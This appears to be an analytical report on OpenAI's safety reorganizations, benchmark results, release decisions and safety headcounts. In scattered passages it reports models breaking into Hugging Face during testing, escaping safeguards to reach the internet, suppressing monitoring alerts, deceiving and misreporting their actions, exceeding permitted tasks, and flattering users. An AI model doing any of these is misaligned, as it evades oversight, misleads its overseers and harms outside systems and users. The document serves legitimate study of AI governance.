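OpenAI changed the Model Spec within weeks of the merger. In the October 2025 post, it described new wording on how the model should support users' real-world relationships, avoid confirming beliefs that may stem from mental distress, respond calmly and kindly to signs of delusion or mania, and notice indirect hints of self-harm. OpenAI said these were longstanding goals that it had only made more explicit. The explicit wording is still useful because staff who write graders have to guess what a vague rule means.

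All four changes are on the safety side of the table, and they came after the behavior team had joined Post Training, so the merger did not stop OpenAI from writing safety rules for behavior. But nobody has said publicly who drafted them. Jang, who had led the writing of the Model Spec, had just left the team, and the clinicians or the safety systems staff may have supplied most of the content.

What the staff did next is even weaker evidence of whether their earlier work was product work. Jang's next project, prototyping new interfaces, was product work by almost any definition, but one founder's choice doesn't show what the other researchers had been doing or where they went. A list of the 14 with their job titles before and after the move would be far more useful, but OpenAI has not published one.

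### Crisis responses before and after the merger

The best public numbers on behavior come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of tests that staff build from difficult conversations modeled on real use. Many of the conversations are very long and contain bad replies from earlier models. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it against OpenAI's policy. The score is the share of replies that don't break the policy.

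One of these tests covers users who show signs of psychosis, mania or isolated delusions, and another covers users who depend unhealthily on ChatGPT. OpenAI created both after releasing the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, then ran that version through them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives results for three models, and the GPT-5.2 card adds a fourth.

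| Model | Date | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant | 15 August 2025 | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, updated | 3 October 2025 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 2025 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.995 | 0.938 |

On the mental health test, the share of replies that broke the policy fell from about 75 percent to under 6 percent in seven weeks. It doubled in November with GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI had made more conversational, then fell almost to zero in December. The November increase is small and has no proven cause, but it is what one would expect if added warmth made it harder for the model to keep its distance from users in distress.

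Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies also found an improvement. They judged that the October model gave 39 percent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in serious mental health conversations, 52 percent fewer for self-harm and suicide, and 42 percent fewer for emotional reliance. Two clinicians judging the same reply agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. Random guessing between two equally common labels would give 50 percent agreement, so the ratings are informative despite a fair amount of disagreement.

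Nobody can tell from these figures what effect the merger had. Chen sent his memo in August, about five to nine weeks before the October update, which is a short time for a new manager to change a team's results. OpenAI was also bringing in the clinicians, rewriting parts of the Model Spec, and facing the Raine family's lawsuit. In September it began testing a system that can switch models when a conversation turns emotional, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. This routing could change what users saw, though it would not change the scores in the table.

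The scores also suggest a wider effort. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 12 of 13 categories improved between August and October, including personal data and help with violent crime, areas where behavior staff may have had little involvement. The two crisis categories improved the most by far. OpenAI's slower Thinking models improved on a different schedule. GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.466 on mental health, GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.684 in November and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.915 in December. A change of manager would presumably have affected both lines of models at about the same time, whereas a special project on the default model would produce something like this gap.

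The test itself was not stable. OpenAI gave the August model 0.507 on emotional reliance in its October addendum and 0.688 two weeks later. The company warns that its measurements may change and that later ones may not be directly comparable. Simon Willison, a software developer, complained that his readers get "vanishingly little detail" about what the Production Benchmarks measure.

A test that a company builds from its old model's mistakes can also exaggerate the new model's improvement. Imagine two models that each fail in one conversation out of ten, but in different ones. On a test made of the old model's failures, the old model would score about zero and the new one about 100 percent, although they are equally safe overall. OpenAI's test is less extreme than this, and such a big jump, together with the clinicians' ratings, makes a real improvement likely, but its size is much harder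 to judge.

Live conversations avoid that problem, but the relevant messages are rare. OpenAI estimated that the October update cut undesired replies by 65 percent in mental health conversations and by about 80 percent where users showed signs of emotional reliance. It also estimated that only about 0.01 percent of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that found all 100 and wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the rest would also produce roughly 10,000 false alarms. Small changes in the detector could then affect the measured rate more than changes in the model.

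In May 2026 OpenAI replaced these tests for its Instant models with simulated users who respond to what the model says, so conversations can go wrong gradually. Graders now check every reply. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.818 on mental health and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.999. This is a better test, but the oldest model in the results is GPT-5.1 Instant, which was released after the merger, so the results can't be used to compare models from before and after it. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi reviewed the results for the larger GPT-5.5 model, saw no improvement on mental health or self-harm, and noted that the measures only check whether the model broke the policy. They don't measure whether a reply that follows the policy is useful to a frightened person.

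### Flattery before and after the merger

Sycophancy is the problem most closely tied to the Model Behavior team, but there seems to be no public measurement that uses the same test on models from before and after the merger. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Instant contain no sycophancy score, which is surprising because the company had to withdraw a GPT-4o update over flattery in April 2025.

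Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores from before the move. Its *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* gives 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for GPT-5 Thinking, with lower scores meaning less flattery. The scores appear to come from OpenAI's own testing. Ren and colleagues found that flattery rose with capability, but GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o and flattered less. The most likely reason is that OpenAI worked deliberately to reduce flattery, and it did that work while the behavior team was still separate. This is modest evidence that the team, or colleagues working on the same problem, achieved something that better general training would not have.

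The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a test by the independent researcher Sam Paech, in which one model plays a trusting, easily influenced user through 30 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o3 scored above 86 points, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. OpenAI's models were well ahead of that rival on this test at the time of the merger, but the results don't show what happened afterward.

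The evidence on GPT-5.1, released three months after the memo, is mostly impressions. *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, a LessWrong review, accuses the model of flattery ("glazing" is slang for it), but also notes that GPT-5 changed much more between August and October than it did in the move to GPT-5.1. One reviewer's impression can't replace a measurement, but this kind of complaint should prompt someone to make one.

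*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a careful audit, shows how hard that would be. It used 14 conversation openings, five about mania or psychosis, five about conspiracies and four on other subjects. It ran each one with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the ordinary chat window and through the API, the connection that software developers use, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns. Two research assistants graded every turn, and so did GPT-5, which meant it was grading some of its own output. In the chat window, ChatGPT-5 flattered users less than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced their delusions less. The API results were very different, and nearly all automated testing uses the API.

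When the researchers retested the same API model two months later, the results had changed. So an outsider who ran a test just before the merger and again that autumn could have found a difference even if OpenAI had not moved any staff. To isolate the merger's effect, someone would need to run one unchanged test on several saved model versions from before and after August 2025. Comparison with a developer that had not moved its behavior team would also help show how much flattery was changing across the industry anyway.

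## Who can delay or stop a release after a move

A sycophancy score protects users only if someone can hold back a model that does badly on it. The dispute over moved staff is largely about whether they lose this release authority, or lose influence over the people who have it. The new reporting line matters little if safety staff win as many arguments inside a training organization as they did outside it, but if they win fewer, they have lost influence even though the headcount still includes them.

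Companies rarely disclose arguments over whether to delay or stop a release. Nearly all the known cases come from OpenAI, and they happened before and after two moves, the Model Behavior merger of August 2025 and the July 2026 change that put the safety teams under a research vice president.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the new version flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The Model Behavior team, still separate at the time, had doubts about the update before it was released.

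OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores answers with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery down.

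Some invented figures show how that can happen. Say the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With 20 percent of the weight on thumbs, the totals are

honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74
flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

and training still favors honesty. Now add a second change that favors agreeable answers just as much, also with 20 percent of the weight:

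honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

Training now favors flattery, although testing either change alone would have found nothing wrong. In this example, that happens once the two additions together make up more than a third of the weight.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to the article, engineers next made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these, giving them to a small share of users and comparing the results. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

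HH also had to go through what the company calls a "vibe check", in which Model Behavior staff talked to the model and judged how it felt. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

None of OpenAI's formal checks backed up the testers. The launch checks included no sycophancy test, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance on the model was not yet part of the release process. The A/B test was also unlikely to catch the fault, because it measured whether users liked the answers, which was close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve.

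OpenAI launched the update despite a few people's unease because the users who tried it had liked it, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call." Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and his product team had come to see the rate at which users returned as an important measure. The objectors had their own team, outside Post Training, and OpenAI gave product metrics more weight than their concerns.

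The two accounts differ on how clearly the team objected. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The Times's sources describe a channel devoted to sycophancy. Both could be true if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but gave decision-makers only a general warning. In that case, the failure was partly that the company had no standard way to raise an objection, which a separate reporting line would not have provided.

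The objectors didn't get everything they wanted, even after users confirmed their concerns. OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, which Sam Altman's remarks implied was also too flattering. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in math, science and coding.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised better training and more guardrails. In its second, it said it would explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch and treat personality, deception and unreliability as reasons to block one, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. Under this policy, announced three months before the merger, doubts like those about HH could in principle stop a launch. OpenAI did not say who would give the approval, so it is unclear whether the behavior team had that job, or kept it under Max Schwarzer.

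There is no public record of the team objecting to anything since the merger, although it certainly had grounds to. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The small drop in crisis-test scores with GPT-5.1 Instant came a month later. Either nobody thought the drop was serious enough to block the launch, or somebody did and was overruled.

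### Two other decisions before the merger

The original launch of GPT-4o, in May 2024, may have been a similar defeat. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of safety testing into one week to keep up with competitors. It quotes an employee who said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. These are allegations by a plaintiff who has every reason to choose the worst evidence. If they are true, the chief executive overruled a safety team that did not report to a training group, and every ordinary reporting line leads to him.

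In the summer of 2025, Altman indefinitely postponed the release of an OpenAI open model, citing safety. Anyone could have downloaded and run the model, and OpenAI could not have recalled it. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Aidan Clark, the research vice president leading the project, as saying that the model was phenomenal in capability but that "our bar for an open source model is high." Clark was a capability leader defending a delay to his own project. He also said he wanted a model to be proud of "along every axis", so safety may have been only one of the reasons. No public account identifies who first raised the safety concern.

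### Warnings about testing in 2026

In 2026, two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

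Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) saw the messages they describe in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, so their account is better evidence than recollections alone. They don't say which teams the two employees belonged to or which executives replied. Employees told them that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but needs to improve its security practices faster.

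The employees wrote their warnings before the July reorganization, when safety systems still had its own head, Johannes Heidecke. If they worked for him, their warnings failed under the arrangement that critics of the reorganization want to restore, but if they worked in research, the case supports those critics.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called it "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. That is an accusation, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. But the emails are the kind of evidence he needs for his case, and they concern the pressure that release dates put on people who wanted safer tests and were not trying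 to stop a release.

### The training pauses of August 2026

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some work on Astra, its next main model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's release because it had concluded that the model might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks.

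Besides delaying Astra's launch, OpenAI began isolating its test environments and monitoring every use of the model as an agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

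OpenAI later reported that, in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another OpenAI test tempted models to attack nearby security systems when they couldn't solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the better behavior, so the pause can account for only part of the improvement. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level but said its safeguards were good enough for release.

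No one has said publicly who asked for the pauses, and TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who decided on them. The safety teams had reported to Mia Glaese for only a few weeks. The attack, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, was probably enough to persuade OpenAI to pause.

Staff may also have had influence because they could leave. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He is an outsider and offered no survey. If he is right, though, staff who are hard to replace keep this influence whoever manages them. It is strongest when many of them share a concern, which is more likely after a public attack than over a chatbot's tone.

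TNW proposed judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI would announce the next pause itself or leave somebody else to discover it. In late September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most advanced models. It disclosed that its newest model had got past new safeguards to reach the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed. The announcement counts in OpenAI's favor, although the unnoticed cases suggest its monitoring had still been poor.

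### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that safety staff placed under research can stop a release came days later. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October.

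The reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra came from internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model deceived more than its predecessor and in some tests gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, whose organization had been under research since July, gave the public explanation.

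Frenkel and colleagues write that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns. Neither they nor Rai names the person who decided to stop the release, so it is unclear how much power Jain's office has. She may have made the decision, recommended it, or only explained someone else's decision.

Releasing the model would also have been unusually awkward at the time, because OpenAI had just paused training and Altman had endorsed a slower pace of development. The company had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before and said more models would follow soon, so it gave up one planned model without losing its place in the market. Still, the decision is evidence against critics' claim that safety staff under research can't stop a launch.

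It also suggests that OpenAI partly kept its promise from May 2025. At the time of the GPT-4o update, the company used deception tests mostly to track progress and seldom to block a launch. Sixteen months later, deception test results helped block one. There is no similar evidence for personality or flattery, the other issues the promise covered.

Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that development should be safe inside the company too, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar." This fits badly with the employees' warnings, which concerned models still in testing. The attack on Hugging Face also happened in testing. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, a disclosure that Bonta cites, according to Associated Press' *California Sues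 OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A power to stop only public launches comes too late for such failures. The safety review that OpenAI requires before internal use would help if reviewers can say no at that stage as firmly as they did in September.

### Formal powers outside the ordinary reporting line

Safety staff who can't persuade their own managers may have other people to turn to. At OpenAI, the first is the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews evidence on severe risks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI consolidated all its safety governance under the group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. The group's leaders rotate every year, so someone else may have been chair when Agarwal left the company in July 2026.

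The group's main limit is that it can only advise the company's leaders, who can approve or reject its recommendations under the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published that April. Its members are also employees who report to managers. The framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a behavior researcher worried about flattery would probably have to raise the concern through the launch approval that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update.

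The Safety and Security Committee has more power because it is a board committee whose members don't report to the chief executive. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. There seems to be no public case of it doing so. That might mean executives usually act before the committee has to, or that concerns rarely reach it in time.

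Staff can write to these bodies, but it isn't clear what happens when they do. According to Financial Express, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 addressed their open letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. The company's research leaders replied publicly, though the committee may have answered privately. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been warning colleagues for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. No public account describes what any of these bodies decided about the issue.

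Anthropic gives formal power over releases to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of its scaling policy, that officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The company then gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Anthropic has revised the policy since, so the duties may have changed. The 2024 arrangement makes it easy to know whom to blame, unlike at OpenAI, where the decision-makers are unnamed. But it gave the safety decision to a research leader, and Kaplan would be ruled out under a strict reporting-line rule for the same reason as Glaese. Anthropic evidently thought that someone with standing in research would judge the risks better, much as Mark Chen argues for OpenAI.

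### The assessors inside OpenAI since November 2026

OpenAI's newest check comes from outside the company. The four organizations it signed up on 16 November will study different things.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to |
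| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | How good and how complete the post-training alignment tests are | About six weeks; it can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

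None of the published terms gives assessors the power to delay a release. Their influence comes from publishing, which OpenAI limits. Under the terms Zvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

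Transluce's study is the most relevant to the 2025 merger because it will look at tests of the post-training stage. A similar review in April 2025 could have pointed out that the launch checks had no test for sycophancy. Six weeks may well be enough time to notice a missing test, but it is probably too short to learn what happened when someone inside the company complained about one.

Critics have focused on whom the assessors can talk to. According to NPR's report in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, employees who aren't on Apollo's approved list can approach it, but Apollo must then tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would deter most people who wanted to complain about their manager. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's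 Slack. Model Behavior's worries about HH were in a Slack channel, so an assessor working under these terms in April 2025 might never have seen them.

The assessors may also have too little time to read what they do get. When METR and another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, their three researchers had six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they said was less reliable than people's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which describes this, comes from an organization that is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves reported the problem.

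OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls.

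### What the episodes support

The table puts the episodes in order. Many of its cells are empty, which is a large part of the problem.

| Episode | Who objected | Where they sat | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 (alleged) | Safety team | Not under a training group, as far as is known | Altman, according to the plaintiff | Launch went ahead |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Model Behavior testers | Separate team | Not public; Turley oversaw the update | Released, then withdrawn within days |
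| Open model, summer 2025 | Not public | Not public | Altman announced the delay | Delayed |
| Warnings about testing, 2026 | Two employees | Not public; before the July reorganization | Top executives | Tests went ahead |
| Training pauses, August 2026 | Not public | Safety teams already under research | Not public | Training resumed under stricter controls |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI researchers | Exact teams not public; safety systems under research | Not public | Release shelved |

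The last column is only weak evidence that safety staff do better under research leaders, because the pattern rests on four cases. The two clearest defeats, the GPT-4o update and the warnings about testing, came before July 2026, and the two clearest successes came after it. If the reorganization made no difference and two of the four objections were bound to succeed anyway, the chance that both successes would fall in the later period is one in six.

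The attack on Hugging Face also came between the defeats and the successes, and it is a far more likely reason for OpenAI's new caution than a change of manager. Anthropic, which made no such reorganization, was also careful with its most capable cyber model that summer. So the record doesn't show that the move helped, but it does count against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that staff under research leaders can't stop anything.

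Another pattern fits the episodes at least as well. Objections succeeded when the people objecting could point to a failed test or a disaster, and failed when they had only their judgment to set against a launch date or an A/B test showing that users liked the change. If this pattern holds, the behavior staff moved in 2025 were in the weakest position to object even before the move, because flattery is hard to measure and users like it. A good sycophancy test that can block a launch may help them more than a change in the reporting line. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases, none of which shows the behavior team objecting from inside Post-Training.

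### A record that would settle the question

OpenAI could settle most of this by keeping a log of objections. For each one, the log would need the date, the model, the fault, the objector's reporting line, the decision-maker's name, and the outcome. It should also record whether the fault later appeared in real use, since managers are right to reject some objections.

The share of objections that succeed would be misleading on its own. In the earlier invented example, if the company acted on every real fault that reached it, the success rate would rise from 60 to 80 percent after the move to the manager with a launch date, even though 16 real faults went unreported. The log therefore also has to include the number of objections staff raise. The company could use a yearly anonymous survey to ask staff how many they kept to themselves.

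It would also need a lot of entries. Suppose half of all objections succeeded before a move and 30 percent afterwards. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each period is about

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

At two objections a week, a company would collect that many in ten or eleven months. The six public episodes span more than two years, so outsiders won't collect that many from news reports.

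OpenAI promised in 2025 to explicitly approve the model's behavior before every launch. Without revealing anything sensitive, it could start stating in each system card who gave the approval and whether any tester advised against it. The board's committee could ask for the full log, which wouldn't need to be public. The California lawsuit might also make some of the emails public if it proceeds far enough.

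Transluce may get the closest look at this question. It and OpenAI plan a second study, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, that would cover how test results affect release decisions. For the findings to bear on the merger, Transluce would also need to ask about decisions made before August 2025, which OpenAI's outline of the study doesn't mention.

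## How the safety headcount changes under each counting rule

Outsiders will keep counting safety staff until OpenAI starts logging objections. Their results depend on which counting rule they use, and they seldom state it. Most counts follow one of four rules or a mixture of them.

| Rule | Who counts | What the counter needs | What outsiders can manage | How a developer could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
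| Team name | Everyone on a team that the company labels as safety | A list of teams and members | A rough count from staff profiles and company web pages | Rename a team |
| Reporting line | Everyone with no capability leader above them, up to a stated level | An organization chart | A count of whole departments, when the press obtains a chart | Give a research manager a safety title |
| Main task | Everyone who spends more than half their time on safety | A description of each person's work | A partial count from job titles and papers | Describe product work as safety work |
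| Share of time | Everyone, in proportion to their time on safety | Each person's hours by task | A guess | Round up many small shares |

A company can quickly raise its count by team name by calling its behavior team "Behavior Safety". Manipulating the count by main task takes more effort, because someone has to describe each person's work, but the cutoff at half of a person's time makes that count sensitive to small changes. If 14 people go from 51 percent safety work to 49 percent, the count drops by 14, although the company has lost only about a quarter of one person's time.

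The share-of-time rule has no such cutoff, but it is almost impossible to apply from outside a company. Even inside, someone has to ask staff how they spend their time, and people may answer differently if they know the total will appear in a press release.

### One company, four counts

A hypothetical company has 1,000 research staff. It labels 100 of them as safety staff, all of whom work under a head of safety. Of these, 79 do safety work full time. Another 14 work on model behavior, spending 60 percent of their time on safety and the rest on matters such as tone. The last 7 do policy research and spend 30 percent of their time on safety.

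The two small groups are the size of OpenAI's Model Behavior team and the seven-person Mission Alignment team that Platformer reported on. Accounts differ on how much policy research Mission Alignment did. The percentages are made up.

By team name or reporting line, the company has 100 safety staff. By main task it has 93, because the policy researchers spend less than half their time on safety. By share of time it has

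14 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.3 + 79 × 1 = 89.5

The company then moves the 14 into post-training and the 7 into other teams, and nobody's work changes. A year later, the behavior staff have shifted toward making the model pleasant and spend only 30 percent of their time on safety. Finally, the company puts the head of safety, with the remaining 79, under its research chief.

| Stage | Team name | Reporting line | Main task | Share of time |
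|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 100 | 100 | 93 | 89.5 |
| The 14 and the 7 move | 79 | 79 | 93 | 89.5 |
| Behavior staff drop to 30 percent | 79 | 79 | 79 | 85.3 |
| The 79 go under the research chief | 79 | 79 or 0 | 79 | 85.3 |

After the first move, a critic can say that the safety staff shrank by 21 percent and the company can say that nothing changed, and both have the arithmetic right. The real loss of safety work in this example comes with the drift a year later. The counts by name and reporting line don't change then, because they already excluded the 14 people who moved. The main-task count falls by 14, which overstates the loss, because the time those people spend on safety falls by the equivalent of 4.2 full-time staff.

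In the last stage, the safety headcount under the reporting-line rule is 79 if the rule follows reporting lines only up to the head of safety and 0 if it follows them one level higher, although none of the 79 people has a new task or a new immediate manager.

The 60 percent figure for the behavior staff also depends on a judgment about how to count tasks that serve both safety and the product, such as reducing flattery. Suppose the staff spend 20 percent of their time on pure safety tasks, such as replies to people in crisis, and 40 percent on mixed ones. Giving half credit for mixed tasks would lower their safety share to 40 percent. Before the company moved anyone, the main-task count would then be 79 instead of 93, and the share-of-time count would be 86.7.

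### Which count fits which question

Share of time is the better measure of how much effort a company puts into safety, and main task is the substitute if hours aren't available. Moving a team does not by itself change that effort, and neither count changes when the 14 and the 7 move. The fall from 100 to 79 comes from a different counting rule and does not show a cut in effort.

Reporting line is a better measure of independent oversight than main task, so a company that answers a question about oversight with the main-task figure of 93 is also using the wrong rule. Even the reporting-line figure of 79 is probably too high, because many of those people may build safeguards, which makes them risk owners rather than overseers. The number whose job is to challenge a release could be far smaller.

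None of the four rules measures the loss of expertise well. If all seven of the company's policy researchers resigned, the main-task count would stay at 93, since it never included them, and the share-of-time count would fall by only 2.1. To measure the loss, someone could list the staff by specialty on a given date and check a year later who is still at the company and working on the same subject. For a group of 7 or 14, an outsider with the names could do most of this from professional profiles.

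### Published headcounts

Daniel Kokotajlo counted people by expertise when he reported in 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, describes the lost staff as people who had left the company. Kokotajlo also told her that some who stayed after Superalignment ended had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. They apparently remained among the 16, so he seems to have counted people by the work they did, whatever team they were on.

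Goldman's list of departed safety staff includes John Schulman, even though he had co-led post-training. But Kokotajlo's count covered only work on artificial general intelligence, the more powerful systems that OpenAI hopes to build, so it left out staff who worked on the safety of existing models, which includes most behavior work.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a later count of the whole field, used a stricter rule. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one) worked on technical AI safety worldwide and 500 on non-technical work such as governance. It gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, plus 10 governance staff each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These figures are informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

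When asked in the comments why the numbers for the big developers were so low, the author said they cover teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. The author conceded that this could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time. Behavior researchers in a post-training group would almost certainly be among them. A reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

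For non-technical organizations, the same author used a share-of-time rule. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the author says they guessed what fraction of each organization's staff focused on AI safety. For the invented company, this mixture of rules would leave out the 14 behavior staff, count the 7 policy researchers as 2.1 and give a total of 81.1, both before and after the move.

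The analysis also can't show the effect of a reorganization over time, because it assumes that each organization has had its present number of safety staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 in both 2010 and 2025. The author acknowledged that this probably makes the early figures too high.

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked four developers for their safety headcounts in early 2026, and they declined. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of her column, says she then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 percent.

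Glass.ai tried to count broadly. It looked beyond safety teams to people with titles such as "member of technical staff", and it included temporary fellows and people who took part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It could have counted a behavior researcher in post-training if her public profile mentioned safety, but it would miss a colleague with the same job whose profile didn't.

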